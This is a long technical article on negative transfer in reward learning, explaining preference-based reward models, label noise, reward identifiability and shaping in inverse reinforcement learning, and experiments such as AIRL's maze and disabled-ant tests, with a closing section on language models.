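# Negative transfer in reward learning: when rewards and preferences learned on one task mislead another

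## What it means to transfer a reward, and what counts as harm

Negative transfer in reward learning occurs when knowledge of human preferences from one task makes a machine-learning system perform worse on another task than it would have without that knowledge. Reward learning means inferring a system's goal from people's judgements or behaviour instead of writing it as a formula. Robotics researchers use it for goals that are hard to specify by hand, and developers of language models use it to make responses more helpful or less harmful. Human judgements are expensive to collect, so developers often reuse what they learned on one task (the source task) for another (the target task).

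Reusing a reward sometimes hurts performance on the target task. In other cases, the transferred reward is worse than one trained on the target task but still better than no reward at all. To tell these outcomes apart, we need some terms and a baseline.

### A delivery robot in two buildings

An imaginary robot carries parcels to a desk in an office. Its state is its position and whether it still holds the parcel. An action is a move to a neighbouring square. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. For example, if the robot moves north and no wall is there, it ends up one square north. A policy assigns an action to every state. The reward is a number for each step, here 10 for delivering the parcel, −4 for rolling over a strip of white carpet and 0 otherwise. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With a factor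 of 0.9, a reward on the third step is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The short route takes three steps and crosses the carpet on the second, so its discounted total is 8.1 − 3.6 = 4.5. The long route takes five steps around the carpet and earns 6.56, so it is the best policy. A robot that crosses the carpet has a regret of 2.06, which is the reward it loses by not following the best policy.

The company then moves the robot to a second building with the same floor plan but a rubber mat in place of the carpet. Nobody minds wheels on the mat, so crossing now earns 8.1, while the detour still earns 6.56. If the robot keeps its old reward and treats the mat as carpet, it takes the detour and earns 1.54 less than it could on every trip, though it still delivers every parcel.

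Real source and target tasks can differ in more ways than this. In the robot tasks in *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024), the states, dynamics, reward and discount factor may all change, while the available actions stay the same. Transferring a reward also differs from transferring a policy. Joshi and Chowdhary (2018) attempted policy transfer in *Cross-Domain Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Target Apprentice*, adapting a policy for balancing a pole on a cart to balancing a bicycle. A policy specifies how to act, whereas a robot given a reward must work out its actions afresh under the new dynamics. This can go wrong even when the goal is unchanged, because reward shaping adds extra terms that leave the best policy unchanged in one environment but may change it in another.

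### From preference labels to a reward model

Nobody has to write down the −4 for carpet. A person can watch pairs of trips and record which was better, and a reward model, usually a neural network, can learn scores that reproduce those preference labels. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B as

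$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where r is the score. For a language model, A and B are two responses to the same prompt. For a robot they are stretches of movement, and Liu and colleagues add up the rewards of the individual steps to get r.

Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over all labelled pairs. If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. The loss is then 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. Training on the label favouring B narrows the gap between the two scores or reverses their order.

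The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change the result. The labels also constrain the model only on the kinds of behaviour that people compared. A reward model can therefore match every source label and still give unreliable scores to behaviour unlike anything in the source data.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations instead of comparisons. The learner observes an expert's trips and looks for a reward that would explain them. To do this, it must assume something about how people act, such as that they usually choose the best route. Under that assumption, a courier who walks round the carpet out of habit will look like someone who dislikes walking on it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) offers some reassurance by showing that, under mild assumptions about human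 behaviour, the error in the inferred reward grows at most linearly with the error in the assumed human model. Tests with simulated biases and real demonstrations supported this finding. But even a perfectly inferred reward may not transfer, since one learned in the first building would still contain the carpet penalty.

### What can be carried over

Developers can transfer the labels themselves. Liu and colleagues match segments of robot movement in the source task to segments in the target task, then use the source labels to compute labels for new pairs of target segments. They train a new reward model on these pairs, but expect some of the labels to be wrong because of bad matches.

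A simpler approach is to carry over the finished reward model and let it score target behaviour directly. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this with language reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They train a model on one set of preferences and test it on another without training on any examples from the second, which is called zero-shot transfer. The model carries over every regularity it learned from the source data, including unwanted ones.

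A third option keeps only the internal representation, the features a network computes before it produces a score, and trains a new scoring layer on target labels. The new labels can correct the old objective if the features still contain what the target task needs. Le and colleagues suspect that training on a single source can push a pretrained model's features towards that source. If so, the new scoring layer would start from worse features than the model had before that training.

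### Negative transfer and its baselines

The term comes from transfer learning, which Torrey and Shavlik, in *Transfer Learning*, define as the improvement of learning on a new task by using knowledge from a related one. Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005), in *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, ran an early experiment on cases where this improvement does not occur. Twenty-one people supplied 3,966 examples of meeting invitations, each marked with the person's decision. The researchers predicted one person's decisions from 2 to 32 of that person's own examples, with or without another person's data. Adding data from a similar person raised accuracy and adding data from a dissimilar person lowered it, but both effects faded as the number of the target person's own examples grew.

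By 2020 there was a large literature on remedies, and Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, reviewed about fifty of them. A precise definition came late. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, proposed the condition

$$R\big(A(S, T)\big) > R\big(A(\varnothing, T)\big),$$

where A is a learning algorithm, S the source data, T the target data and R the expected error on the target task. The difference between the two sides is the negative transfer gap, and a positive gap means harm. The same algorithm has to stand on both sides, because otherwise a weak algorithm could make good source data look bad. Nor can one compare the best algorithm that has the source data with the best that lacks it. An algorithm is free to ignore its source data, so the best one with access never does worse, and negative transfer would be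 impossible by definition.

The definition measures harm against how well the system could do alone. Wang and colleagues showed this with image classification across 31 object categories, using product photographs from Amazon as the source and digital camera photographs as the target. They distorted each source image with probability 0.7 and, independently, replaced its label with a random one at the same probability.

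| Share of target training images with labels | Accuracy with source data | Accuracy without source data (computed from the gap) | Negative transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 4.1% | −17.2 |
| 10% | 49.6% | 50.8% | +1.2 |
| 30% | 70.2% | 79.1% | +8.9 |
| 50% | 70.6% | 89.4% | +18.8 |

Here the harm grows with target data, whereas Rosenstein and colleagues saw it fade, probably because the algorithms differ. Their method estimates how closely two people's habits agree and can weaken the link between them as evidence comes in, while the network in the table treats all source examples as equally useful. When Wang and colleagues modified the network to give less weight to source examples unlike the target data, the gap in this test was negative at every level of labelling. Plain reward-model training on pooled labels resembles the unmodified network, since the Bradley-Terry loss does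 not discount labels from the source.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trying to maximise reward, has a definition in terms of regret. Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, divide the regret of the transferred policy by the regret of a baseline policy:

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda^{*}T - R_{\text{transferred}}}{\lambda^{*}T - R_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

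In this formula, λ* is the best achievable average reward per step, T is now the number of steps, and each R is the total reward that a policy collects. A ratio above 1 is negative transfer, and a ratio of 1 or less counts as positive, even if the source changed nothing. Zhan and colleagues study a student that takes advice from a teacher. Their bound on the student's regret scales with 1 − β + ρβ, where β is the weight on the advice. If the teacher has three times the baseline's regret (ρ = 3) and the student follows it half the time (β = 0.5), the bound doubles.

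Their definition compares policies, so applying it to a learned reward requires training a policy on that reward and scoring the policy with the target task's true reward. For the delivery robot, using discounted totals per trip instead of undiscounted ones, the borrowed reward gives a regret of 1.54. A robot that would otherwise stand still has a regret of 8.1, so the ratio of the two is 0.19 and the old reward clearly helps. If the robot had instead already learned to cross the mat on nine trips in ten and make the detour on the tenth, its regret would be 0.15, and the same borrowed reward would have a ratio of 10. Zhan and colleagues likewise point out that even high-quality knowledge can cause negative transfer when the target learner can outperform it.

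Most experiments on language reward models report pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. The figures below are invented, for a model trained on the source task that reaches 58% pairwise accuracy on the target task.

| Baseline | Accuracy (invented) | Source-trained model, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 8 points better |
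| Untuned model | 62% | 4 points worse |
| Target-trained model | 80% | 22 points worse |

The 22 points are the transfer gap, which measures what the developer lost by not collecting target labels. This gap would exist even if the source labels had been useful. The 4 points are the negative transfer, because without the source labels the developer would still have had the untuned model (the same pretrained network before any preference training). Beating chance does not prove that transfer worked or that it did no harm.

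Wang and colleagues considered negative transfer unlikely in the zero-shot case because a system without target labels is close to random. That is true of their own baseline, at 4%, but often not of a pretrained language model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that the untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned the harmful answer a higher probability than the alternative in only 13% of pairs about finance. A reward model trained from it on 1,000 medical pairs, which had come to favour harmful medical answers, scored the harmful answer higher in 83% of the finance pairs. The comparison is imperfect, since a reward model is trained to score answers while a language model is never asked to rank them by probability. Even so, the source-trained model did far worse on finance than both the untuned model and chance.

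Published "gains" may also be measured against a baseline other than the untuned model. Le and colleagues train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, then measure how much it outperforms that weak teacher on a new dataset. Both models learned from the same source. If the weak teacher in the invented example scored 55%, the strong model would show a 3-point gain but still score 4 points below the untuned model.

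### Random error and systematic error

Source labels contain mistakes, and their effect depends on whether they are random or systematically favor certain responses. Suppose raters reverse a fraction ε of labels at random. A response that people would otherwise prefer with probability p then wins with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. As long as ε is below one half, this exceeds 50% exactly when p does. Random reversals therefore weaken the signal without changing which response is preferred, and more labels can compensate for the weaker signal.

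Experiments support this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), random noise in 25% of the labels lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 0.843 to 0.804. Entirely random labels gave 0.532, about chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that its scaling trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and suggests that more samples are needed for the noise to average out. Human mistakes are probably concentrated in comparisons between responses of similar quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates them this way, making a correct label more likely as the difference in quality grows. Labels with such errors still favor the better response on average.

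Collecting more labels does not correct systematic error. An example in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. More labels from this annotator only make the preference easier to learn. It is also not enough for raters to work independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that the effects of stress on raters average out if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but remain if working conditions push judgements persistently in one direction. They also suggest that strain from labelling harmful content could affect the same workers' judgements when they later rank responses. This would be a transfer between tasks within the rater, but they have only proposed an audit and have not yet tested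 the hypothesis.

The arithmetic is clearest in Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, who study cheap labels from an imperfect model alongside scarce human ones. They calculate the expected squared error of the training gradient, the direction in which one training step moves the model. If all N labels are cheap ones, their formula reduces to

$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}.$$

B is the bias, the difference between the average gradient under the cheap labels and the average under correct ones, and σ_f² is the variance of the cheap-label gradient across examples. Adding more cheap labels shrinks the second term but doesn't change B². Training on n human labels alone has no bias, and its error is σ²/n, where σ² is the corresponding variance for human labels.

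The same scheme applies to borrowed source labels if they are treated as the cheap labels. Suppose, again as an invented case, that both variances are 1 and B² is 0.01. With 10,000 borrowed labels, a developer does better using target labels alone once there are more than 99 of them. A million borrowed labels raise that break-even point only to 100. The image experiment showed the same pattern, in which an unchanged source helped at first but did harm as target labels accumulated. The calculation covers a single training step and assumes that both sets of labels concern the same kinds of input, so it accounts for errors in the labels but not for changes in what the model has to judge.

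### Changed inputs and changed goals

A distribution shift is a change in the inputs, such as when the robot meets a blue carpet after training only on white ones, or a reward model trained on cooking questions receives questions about tax. What makes an answer good may stay the same. In an objective mismatch, the source task rewards something that the target task should not reward, as with the penalty for crossing the mat. More varied source data can help with unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't fix a mismatch if all of it rewards the wrong thing.

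Wang and colleagues use "distribution shift" for both changes in inputs and changes in labels, but one of their experiments separates the two. They used two similar image collections, one from a webcam and one from a digital camera, and distorted every source image while leaving the source labels correct. With labels on 30% of the target training images, the source data still helped all three methods they tried, by 6 to 8 points. When they distorted images and randomised labels, each with probability 0.9, the source data lowered one of those methods' scores by 8 points. This is evidence that wrong labels do more damage than distorted inputs, though only for image classification and for a pair of collections chosen because they were alike. A change in inputs can more easily mislead a reward model, which may rely on a spurious feature that merely accompanied the preferred answers in the source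 data. If the new inputs break that association, the model can end up rewarding the wrong thing.

Preference datasets rarely allow such a clean separation. The datasets that Le and colleagues compare can differ in their prompts, response styles, annotator instructions and standards of preference all at once. A drop in accuracy between two of them could come from unfamiliar prompts, a different idea of what counts as helpful, or both.

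## Mathematical results and control experiments: the same goal in a changed environment

In control problems, unlike in most preference datasets, a researcher can keep the goal fixed while moving a wall or weakening a robot's leg, then check whether a reward learned before the change still produces good behaviour. If it doesn't, a change in what people want cannot be the cause.

### Two buttons

An agent has two buttons. In the source task, the right button takes it to a goal worth 1, and the left button takes it to an empty room. An expert always presses right. A learner watching the expert might infer that the goal is worth 1, or that pressing the right button is worth 1. Both rewards give each action the same score in the source task, so both explain every demonstration.

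After the controls are swapped, an agent rewarded for reaching the goal presses left and earns 1. An agent rewarded for pressing right still presses right and earns 0, while choosing a button at random would earn 0.5 on average. The second reward therefore causes negative transfer relative to random choice, even though it worked perfectly on the source task. More demonstrations with the old controls would not have revealed the problem, because the expert would have pressed right every time.

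Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a reward partially identifiable because behaviour narrows down the candidates without singling one out. Some of the ambiguity is easy to remove. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert. Many methods exclude it by assuming entropy regularisation, meaning that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Such an expert still takes inferior actions, but takes them less often the worse they are, so its action frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Even under this assumption, a family of rewards still fits demonstrations from a single environment.

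### Potential-based shaping

The members of that family differ by a kind of reward shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999:

$$\hat r(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Shaping preserves the best policy because the terms it adds at intermediate states cancel. The step from s₀ to s₁ adds γΦ(s₁), and the next step subtracts Φ(s₁), which is discounted to γΦ(s₁). If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy because they all start at s₀.

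For the delivery robot, the short route across the carpet earned 4.5 and the detour 6.56. A potential of 3 at the start and 0 after delivery lowers both totals by 3, to 1.5 and 3.56. The detour still earns 2.06 more, whatever potentials the squares in between have. Shaping can also speed up training in the source environment, since a potential that rises towards the desk gives the robot feedback at every step.

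The cancellation works only if Φ(s′) refers to the state that the robot actually reaches. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that attaches reward to states and actions alone. If action a in state s always led to the state T(s, a) in the source, the learner may end up with

$$\hat r(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma\,\Phi\big(T(s, a)\big) - \Phi(s).$$

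Under new dynamics the same action leads somewhere else, but its reward still includes the potential of the old destination. The potential terms no longer cancel, so the best policy can change. The reward for pressing the right button fails in the same way, because pressing it was rewarded only for where the button used to lead.

A reward that takes the next state as a separate input avoids this mistake, because the potential is then evaluated at the state the robot actually reaches. But the learner has seen next states only in the proportions that the old dynamics produced, which leaves a different ambiguity.

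### Changed dynamics and changed discount factors

Skalse and Abate study rewards of this wider kind, and their impossibility results cover changes in both the dynamics and the discount factor. The results concern what can be inferred from behaviour, so they apply to every algorithm based on the same assumption about how the expert acts, such as that the expert is optimal or entropy-regularised.

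A small example shows why new dynamics cause problems. In the source task, pressing a button leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and nothing further happens in either room. Waiting earns 0. The expert's choice depends only on the average reward for pressing, so demonstrations cannot distinguish the three rewards below. In the target task, the button leads to room A nine times in ten.

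| Reward for reaching room A | Reward for reaching room B | Average in the source | Average in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | −9 | 1 | 9 |
| −9 | 11 | 1 | −7 |

A learner that chose the reward in the last row would tell the agent to wait. Such rewards exist wherever an action's next-state probabilities change, however slightly. If they change for every action in every state, then for any target behaviour, some reward fits the source perfectly and makes that behaviour optimal. Smaller changes require more extreme rewards, so limiting the size of rewards weakens the result somewhat.

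Now keep the dynamics and change only the discount factor, from γ₁ in the source to γ₂ in the target. Shaping with γ₁ cancels only for an agent that discounts by γ₁. For any other agent it adds

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma_2^{\,t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

to the total, which amounts to an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) on every step. If the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, a state with a potential of 100 costs the agent 9 per visit. Source behaviour puts no limit on Φ, so this term can outweigh the true reward unless actions have no influence on which states follow.

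A learned reward that fits the source perfectly may work in the target, but the fit does not guarantee good behaviour there. The learner has to choose among the rewards that fit, and whether it selects one that transfers depends on its design.

### When people judge by regret

Preference labels can also lead to a shaped reward unintentionally. The usual model assumes that people compare two trajectory segments by the reward collected in each. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox et al., 2023) examines what a learner recovers if people compare them by regret instead.

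Suppose delivery is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot stands two steps from the desk. The best discounted total it can achieve is 9. In the first clip, it steps towards the desk, which collects nothing but leaves a total of 9 still possible. In the second, it steps away, which also collects nothing and lowers the best possible total, measured from the starting square, to 7.29. Someone who counts only collected reward would rate the clips equally, but someone who judges by regret would see a loss of 1.71 in the second and, under the Bradley-Terry formula with regret in place of reward, prefer the first about 85% of the time.

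A learner that assumes labels reflect collected reward will conclude that the step towards the desk is itself worth 1.71 more than the step away. What it has learned is the optimal advantage function, which for deterministic dynamics is

$$A^*(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s),$$

where V*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s. This is the shaping formula with V* as the potential. Knox and colleagues find that the mistake is not particularly harmful if the designer avoids one specific pitfall, because the learned function works as a heavily shaped reward. They still consider it better to use the advantage for what it is, and simply take the action with the highest value.

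Their argument applies to the environment in which people gave the labels. If the environment changes, V* describes prospects that no longer exist. For example, if builders close the corridor, so that the only way to the desk begins with a step away from it, the learned function still counts that step as a loss of 1.71. Regret-based labels therefore make the learned reward depend on the source dynamics, even if the raters are perfectly consistent and want the same thing in both buildings.

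### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues prevent the learner from attaching reward to actions. They call a learned reward disentangled from a set of dynamics if it has the same best policy as the true reward under each of them. Their theorem assumes that the true and learned rewards both depend only on the current state and that the learned reward reproduces the expert's policy in the source environment. It also requires decomposable dynamics. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and dynamics are decomposable if chains of links connect all the states. Fu and colleagues claim that under these conditions the learned reward is disentangled from all dynamics.

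The proof is short when every action has only one possible result. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by shaping, and that from state s one action leads to x and another to y. A state-only reward gives both actions the same score, so the shaping terms γΦ(x) − Φ(s) and γΦ(y) − Φ(s) must be equal, and hence Φ(x) = Φ(y). Repeating this argument along the chains of links shows that Φ is the same in every state. The learned reward can then differ from the true one only by a constant, which does not affect the best policy.

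The argument fails when the dynamics are random, because the actions then need to agree only on the average potential over next states, and they can do so even when the potentials differ. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a two-state example. Whatever the agent does, it lands in state 0 with probability 0.75 and in state 1 with probability 0.25. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Since actions make no difference, an entropy-regularised expert acts at random, and would do the same under the opposite reward of −1 in state 1. Both rewards are state-only, and the dynamics are decomposable because each state can lead to either. But in a target environment where the agent can choose its next state, an agent trained on the opposite reward goes to state 0 and earns no true reward,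 while one choosing at random would spend half its time in state 1. The theorem as stated is therefore reliable only for deterministic dynamics.

Conversely, a reward disentangled from all dynamics does not have to be state-only. Adding shaping computed from the actual next state never changes the best policy, even though the shaping depends on more than the current state.

Decomposability has drawn criticism for another reason. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find it overly restrictive and hard to verify, and propose the condition

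$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |S| - 1$$

in its place. P is the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the best policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. Their analysis takes the discount factor towards 1. Using random matrix theory, they show that a large, randomly drawn P meets the condition with high probability, and conclude that poor transfer in practice must come from the training algorithm.

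The condition is easy to meet, since it holds in any environment where the best policy can eventually get from every state to every other. It also holds in the two-state environment, where P − I has the rows (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, −0.75) and therefore rank 1, yet the opposite reward fits the expert there and fails to transfer. Zhang and colleagues assume a single best action in each state, which this case lacks, but they say their results hold without that assumption. The weak point in their derivation is a step that averages over the expert's actions, which discards the comparison between actions that fixed the potential in the original proof. This makes the theorem less persuasive than their experiments.

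Some goals also can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the state. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, argue that requiring a state-only reward is too strict for many environments. For instance, a robot that should save its battery needs a reward for how it moves as well as for where it is. Their method lets the reward depend on actions too, but first passes states and actions through encoders, which are networks trained to keep as little information as possible about the next state.

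### Demonstrations under several dynamics

Researchers can also remove ambiguity by watching experts pursue the same goal in different environments. If someone had also demonstrated the two-button task with the controls swapped, a reward for pressing right could not have explained both demonstrations.

For rewards over states and actions, each environment leaves open its own family of shapings, with one free number per state. Earlier work showed that two environments together leave only a constant undetermined if

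$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,E - \gamma P_0,\;\; E - \gamma P_1\,] = 2|S| - 1,$$

where P₀ and P₁ hold the transition probabilities for each state and action, and E is the matrix that assigns each state's value to all of its actions. For unrestricted rewards of this kind, exact transfer to arbitrary dynamics requires the learner to recover the reward up to a constant.

This result assumes that the learner knows both experts' policies exactly. It can mislead when the number of demonstrations is finite, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show by adding a second environment to their two-state example. In the new environment, the agent's choice matters in only one state, where it shifts the odds by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but when β is small, the second expert also acts almost at random. The opposite reward is then nearly right for both experts, and a modest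 sample could not rule it out.

They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The shapings that an environment leaves open form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards, and the principal angles between two such subspaces measure how different the two ambiguities are. The smallest angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second, θ₂, controls transfer:

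$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

In this bound, ε̂ is how far from optimal the experts may appear under the learned reward. A policy optimised for that reward can lose at most ε in any environment with the same states and actions. The constants η and σ depend on the problem and on the form of the entropy bonus. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound.

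The bound is often too large to use as a numerical estimate. For the standard entropy bonus, it contains the factors |A|^(2+H) and exp(2RH/τ), where |A| is the number of actions, H is 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest reward and τ is the weight on the bonus. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and R = τ = 1, these factors alone multiply to about 2 trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their conditions are sufficient for the worst case, and they leave tighter constants to later work. The theorem is more useful for choosing pairs of environments than for estimating how many demonstrations are enough.

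Their experiment supports that reading. An agent moved on a grid where wind could push it one square further, and two experts demonstrated the task under winds from different directions. The researchers then tested the learned reward in two new environments. One had wind from a third direction, and the other had no wind but had shifted controls, so each command produced a different move. Stronger wind widened the angle between the experts' environments, and the reward transferred better to both tests.

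For a single expert the same paper gives a guarantee that covers only nearby dynamics. The bound is

$$\varepsilon_P = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}\right\},$$

where D is the largest distance between two rewards that the learner considers possible, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between source and target. Better demonstrations shrink only the term with ε̂. The other term grows as the target's dynamics move away from the source's, so a learner confined to one environment gets no guarantee of perfect transfer however long it watches. The limit on the size of rewards enters through D.

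### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Different environments are useful only if they are well chosen. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration from a fixed set. The learner first cycles through the set to roughly estimate the reward. It then calculates how much each environment would reveal about the parts of the reward it is still uncertain about, and requests a demonstration in the most informative one.

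They prove that, after the initial cycle, the worst loss across the set falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent components of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. For a target outside the set, the bound has a second term for reward components that matter in the target but that no available environment reveals. Adding a suitable environment to the set can reduce this term, but more demonstrations cannot.

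In one test, the researchers generated sets of ten environments with 20 states and five actions each, collected 100 demonstrations, and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. Every pair of environments differed substantially in the uniformly diverse sets, while the arbitrarily diverse sets included some environments that were alike and others that differed from the rest.

| Method | Worst loss × 100, uniformly diverse sets | Worst loss × 100, arbitrarily diverse sets |
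|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Initial cycle, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments all differ, cycling through them works almost as well as clever selection, so variety matters more than how they are chosen. The last two rows are more relevant to harm. A reward learned in one environment did worse here than a copied policy, even though the policy was tied to its old dynamics. A plausible explanation is that training on the reward drives the agent towards whatever the demonstrations left undetermined, whereas copying a policy involves no such search. Both methods use source data, and the table includes no agent without it, so it cannot show negative transfer in the strict sense.

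In a further test with 100 random mazes, active choice without the initial cycle needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. Active choice often selected unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary square is better than another. All these environments were small enough for exact calculation, and the theory requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features.

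### The maze and the ant

The best-known experiments on changed dynamics are older and use larger problems. Fu and colleagues built an algorithm on the state-only idea, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It alternates between training a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a step came from the expert or from the learner's current policy, and training the policy to fool it. The discriminator has the form

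$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a. The network g is meant to capture the reward and h the shaping. After training, the researchers keep g and discard h. In a deterministic environment with a state-only true reward, an ideally trained g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals V* plus a constant. If f is instead a free function of state and action, it converges to the optimal advantage, the same function that regret-based preferences produce.

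They first tested this in random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal after the researchers redrew all the transition probabilities. The version with actions was only marginally better than random behaviour, which is a large transfer gap but not negative transfer.

In the maze task, a point had to reach a goal by going round the left side of a wall. For the test, the researchers changed the wall so that the only way round was on the right. The state-only version of AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal. Rewards that included actions encouraged the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocked.

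The other task used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which had learned to run forwards. For the test, the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. Arnob (2020), who reused both tasks in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this made the affected joints about 150 times harder to move. The ant needed a new gait, and with the state-only reward it learned to turn towards its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs. The scores are means over five runs.

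| What the researchers transferred | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| Nothing: training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from GAN-GCL | −43.4 |
| State-and-action reward from GAN-GCL | −44.8 |
| Policy from GAIL | −58.8 |

GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that judges whole trajectories, and GAIL imitates the expert's policy without recovering a usable reward. GAN-GCL scored only 460.6 on the intact ant, against the expert's 1,537.9, so its failure here is weak evidence about shaping. GAIL is the better comparison, because it scored 1,358.7 on the intact ant but could not move the disabled one forwards. Even the policy trained on the successful learned reward scored only 41% as much as one trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues did not report an untrained policy's score on the disabled ant, so the negative scores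 do not establish negative transfer.

Leaving actions out of the reward also lowered performance in the source task. On a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward over states and actions but 891.9 with a state-only reward. A developer who chose the version that performed better in the source task would have chosen the reward over states and actions, despite the theoretical reasons to avoid it.

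### Later tests of adversarial rewards

Several researchers later found that AIRL transferred poorly, and some blamed its theory. Zhang and colleagues suspected the training method. They repeated the maze and disabled-ant tests and added mazes with more complicated walls and an ant with legs twice as long. In one setup, they learned the reward with PPO, an algorithm that uses only data from the current policy, and then trained the new policy with SAC, which also reuses old data. The results came close to those from training on the true reward in all five tests. When they used SAC to learn the reward, transfer was poor.

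The reward had the same form in both cases, so a state-only reward evidently does not ensure transfer by itself. The theorem assumes that training has converged on the right function, and an unstable training method may never converge on it. A failed transfer in one of these experiments is therefore weak evidence about the theory.

Luo and colleagues describe another way adversarial training can spoil a reward. The discriminator always learns to separate the expert from the current policy, so as the policy improves, the discriminator gradually loses its ability to recognise the clumsy behaviour of early training. A new policy in the target environment starts out clumsy, and a reward taken from the final discriminator may mislead it. Their method therefore combines discriminators from different stages of training. In four simulated control tasks with changed dynamics, it produced rewards closer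 to the true one and higher scores than competing adversarial methods.

### Where language models fit

How much of this applies to language models depends on what counts as a step. If a reward model scores a complete response and the exchange ends there, choosing a response is a single decision with no next state, so the score cannot contain a hidden potential. If every token is a step, the next state is the old text plus one token, whatever the task. In either case, a change in dynamics alone cannot explain why a reward model trained on cooking questions fails on tax questions.

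Dynamics matter when something outside the model determines what comes next, such as a user's reply or a program's output. For example, raters may favour clarifying questions because the users in the source data answered them helpfully, and a reward model may then learn that asking is good in itself. If users of the next product tend to leave when the assistant asks them something, that reward model would still reward asking, even though it no longer tends to get helpful answers.

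The guarantees suggest what a developer might do about this, but the analogies in the last column of the table do not follow from the theorems.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| State-only reward (Fu and colleagues) | Deterministic, decomposable dynamics; a true reward that ignores actions; an exact match with the expert's policy | Scoring the result an agent leaves behind, such as working code, and not the steps it took |
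| Two experts (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | A finite set of states, all of them visited; near-optimal, entropy-regularised experts with the same reward | Labels from two groups of users who respond very differently but whose raters apply the same standard |
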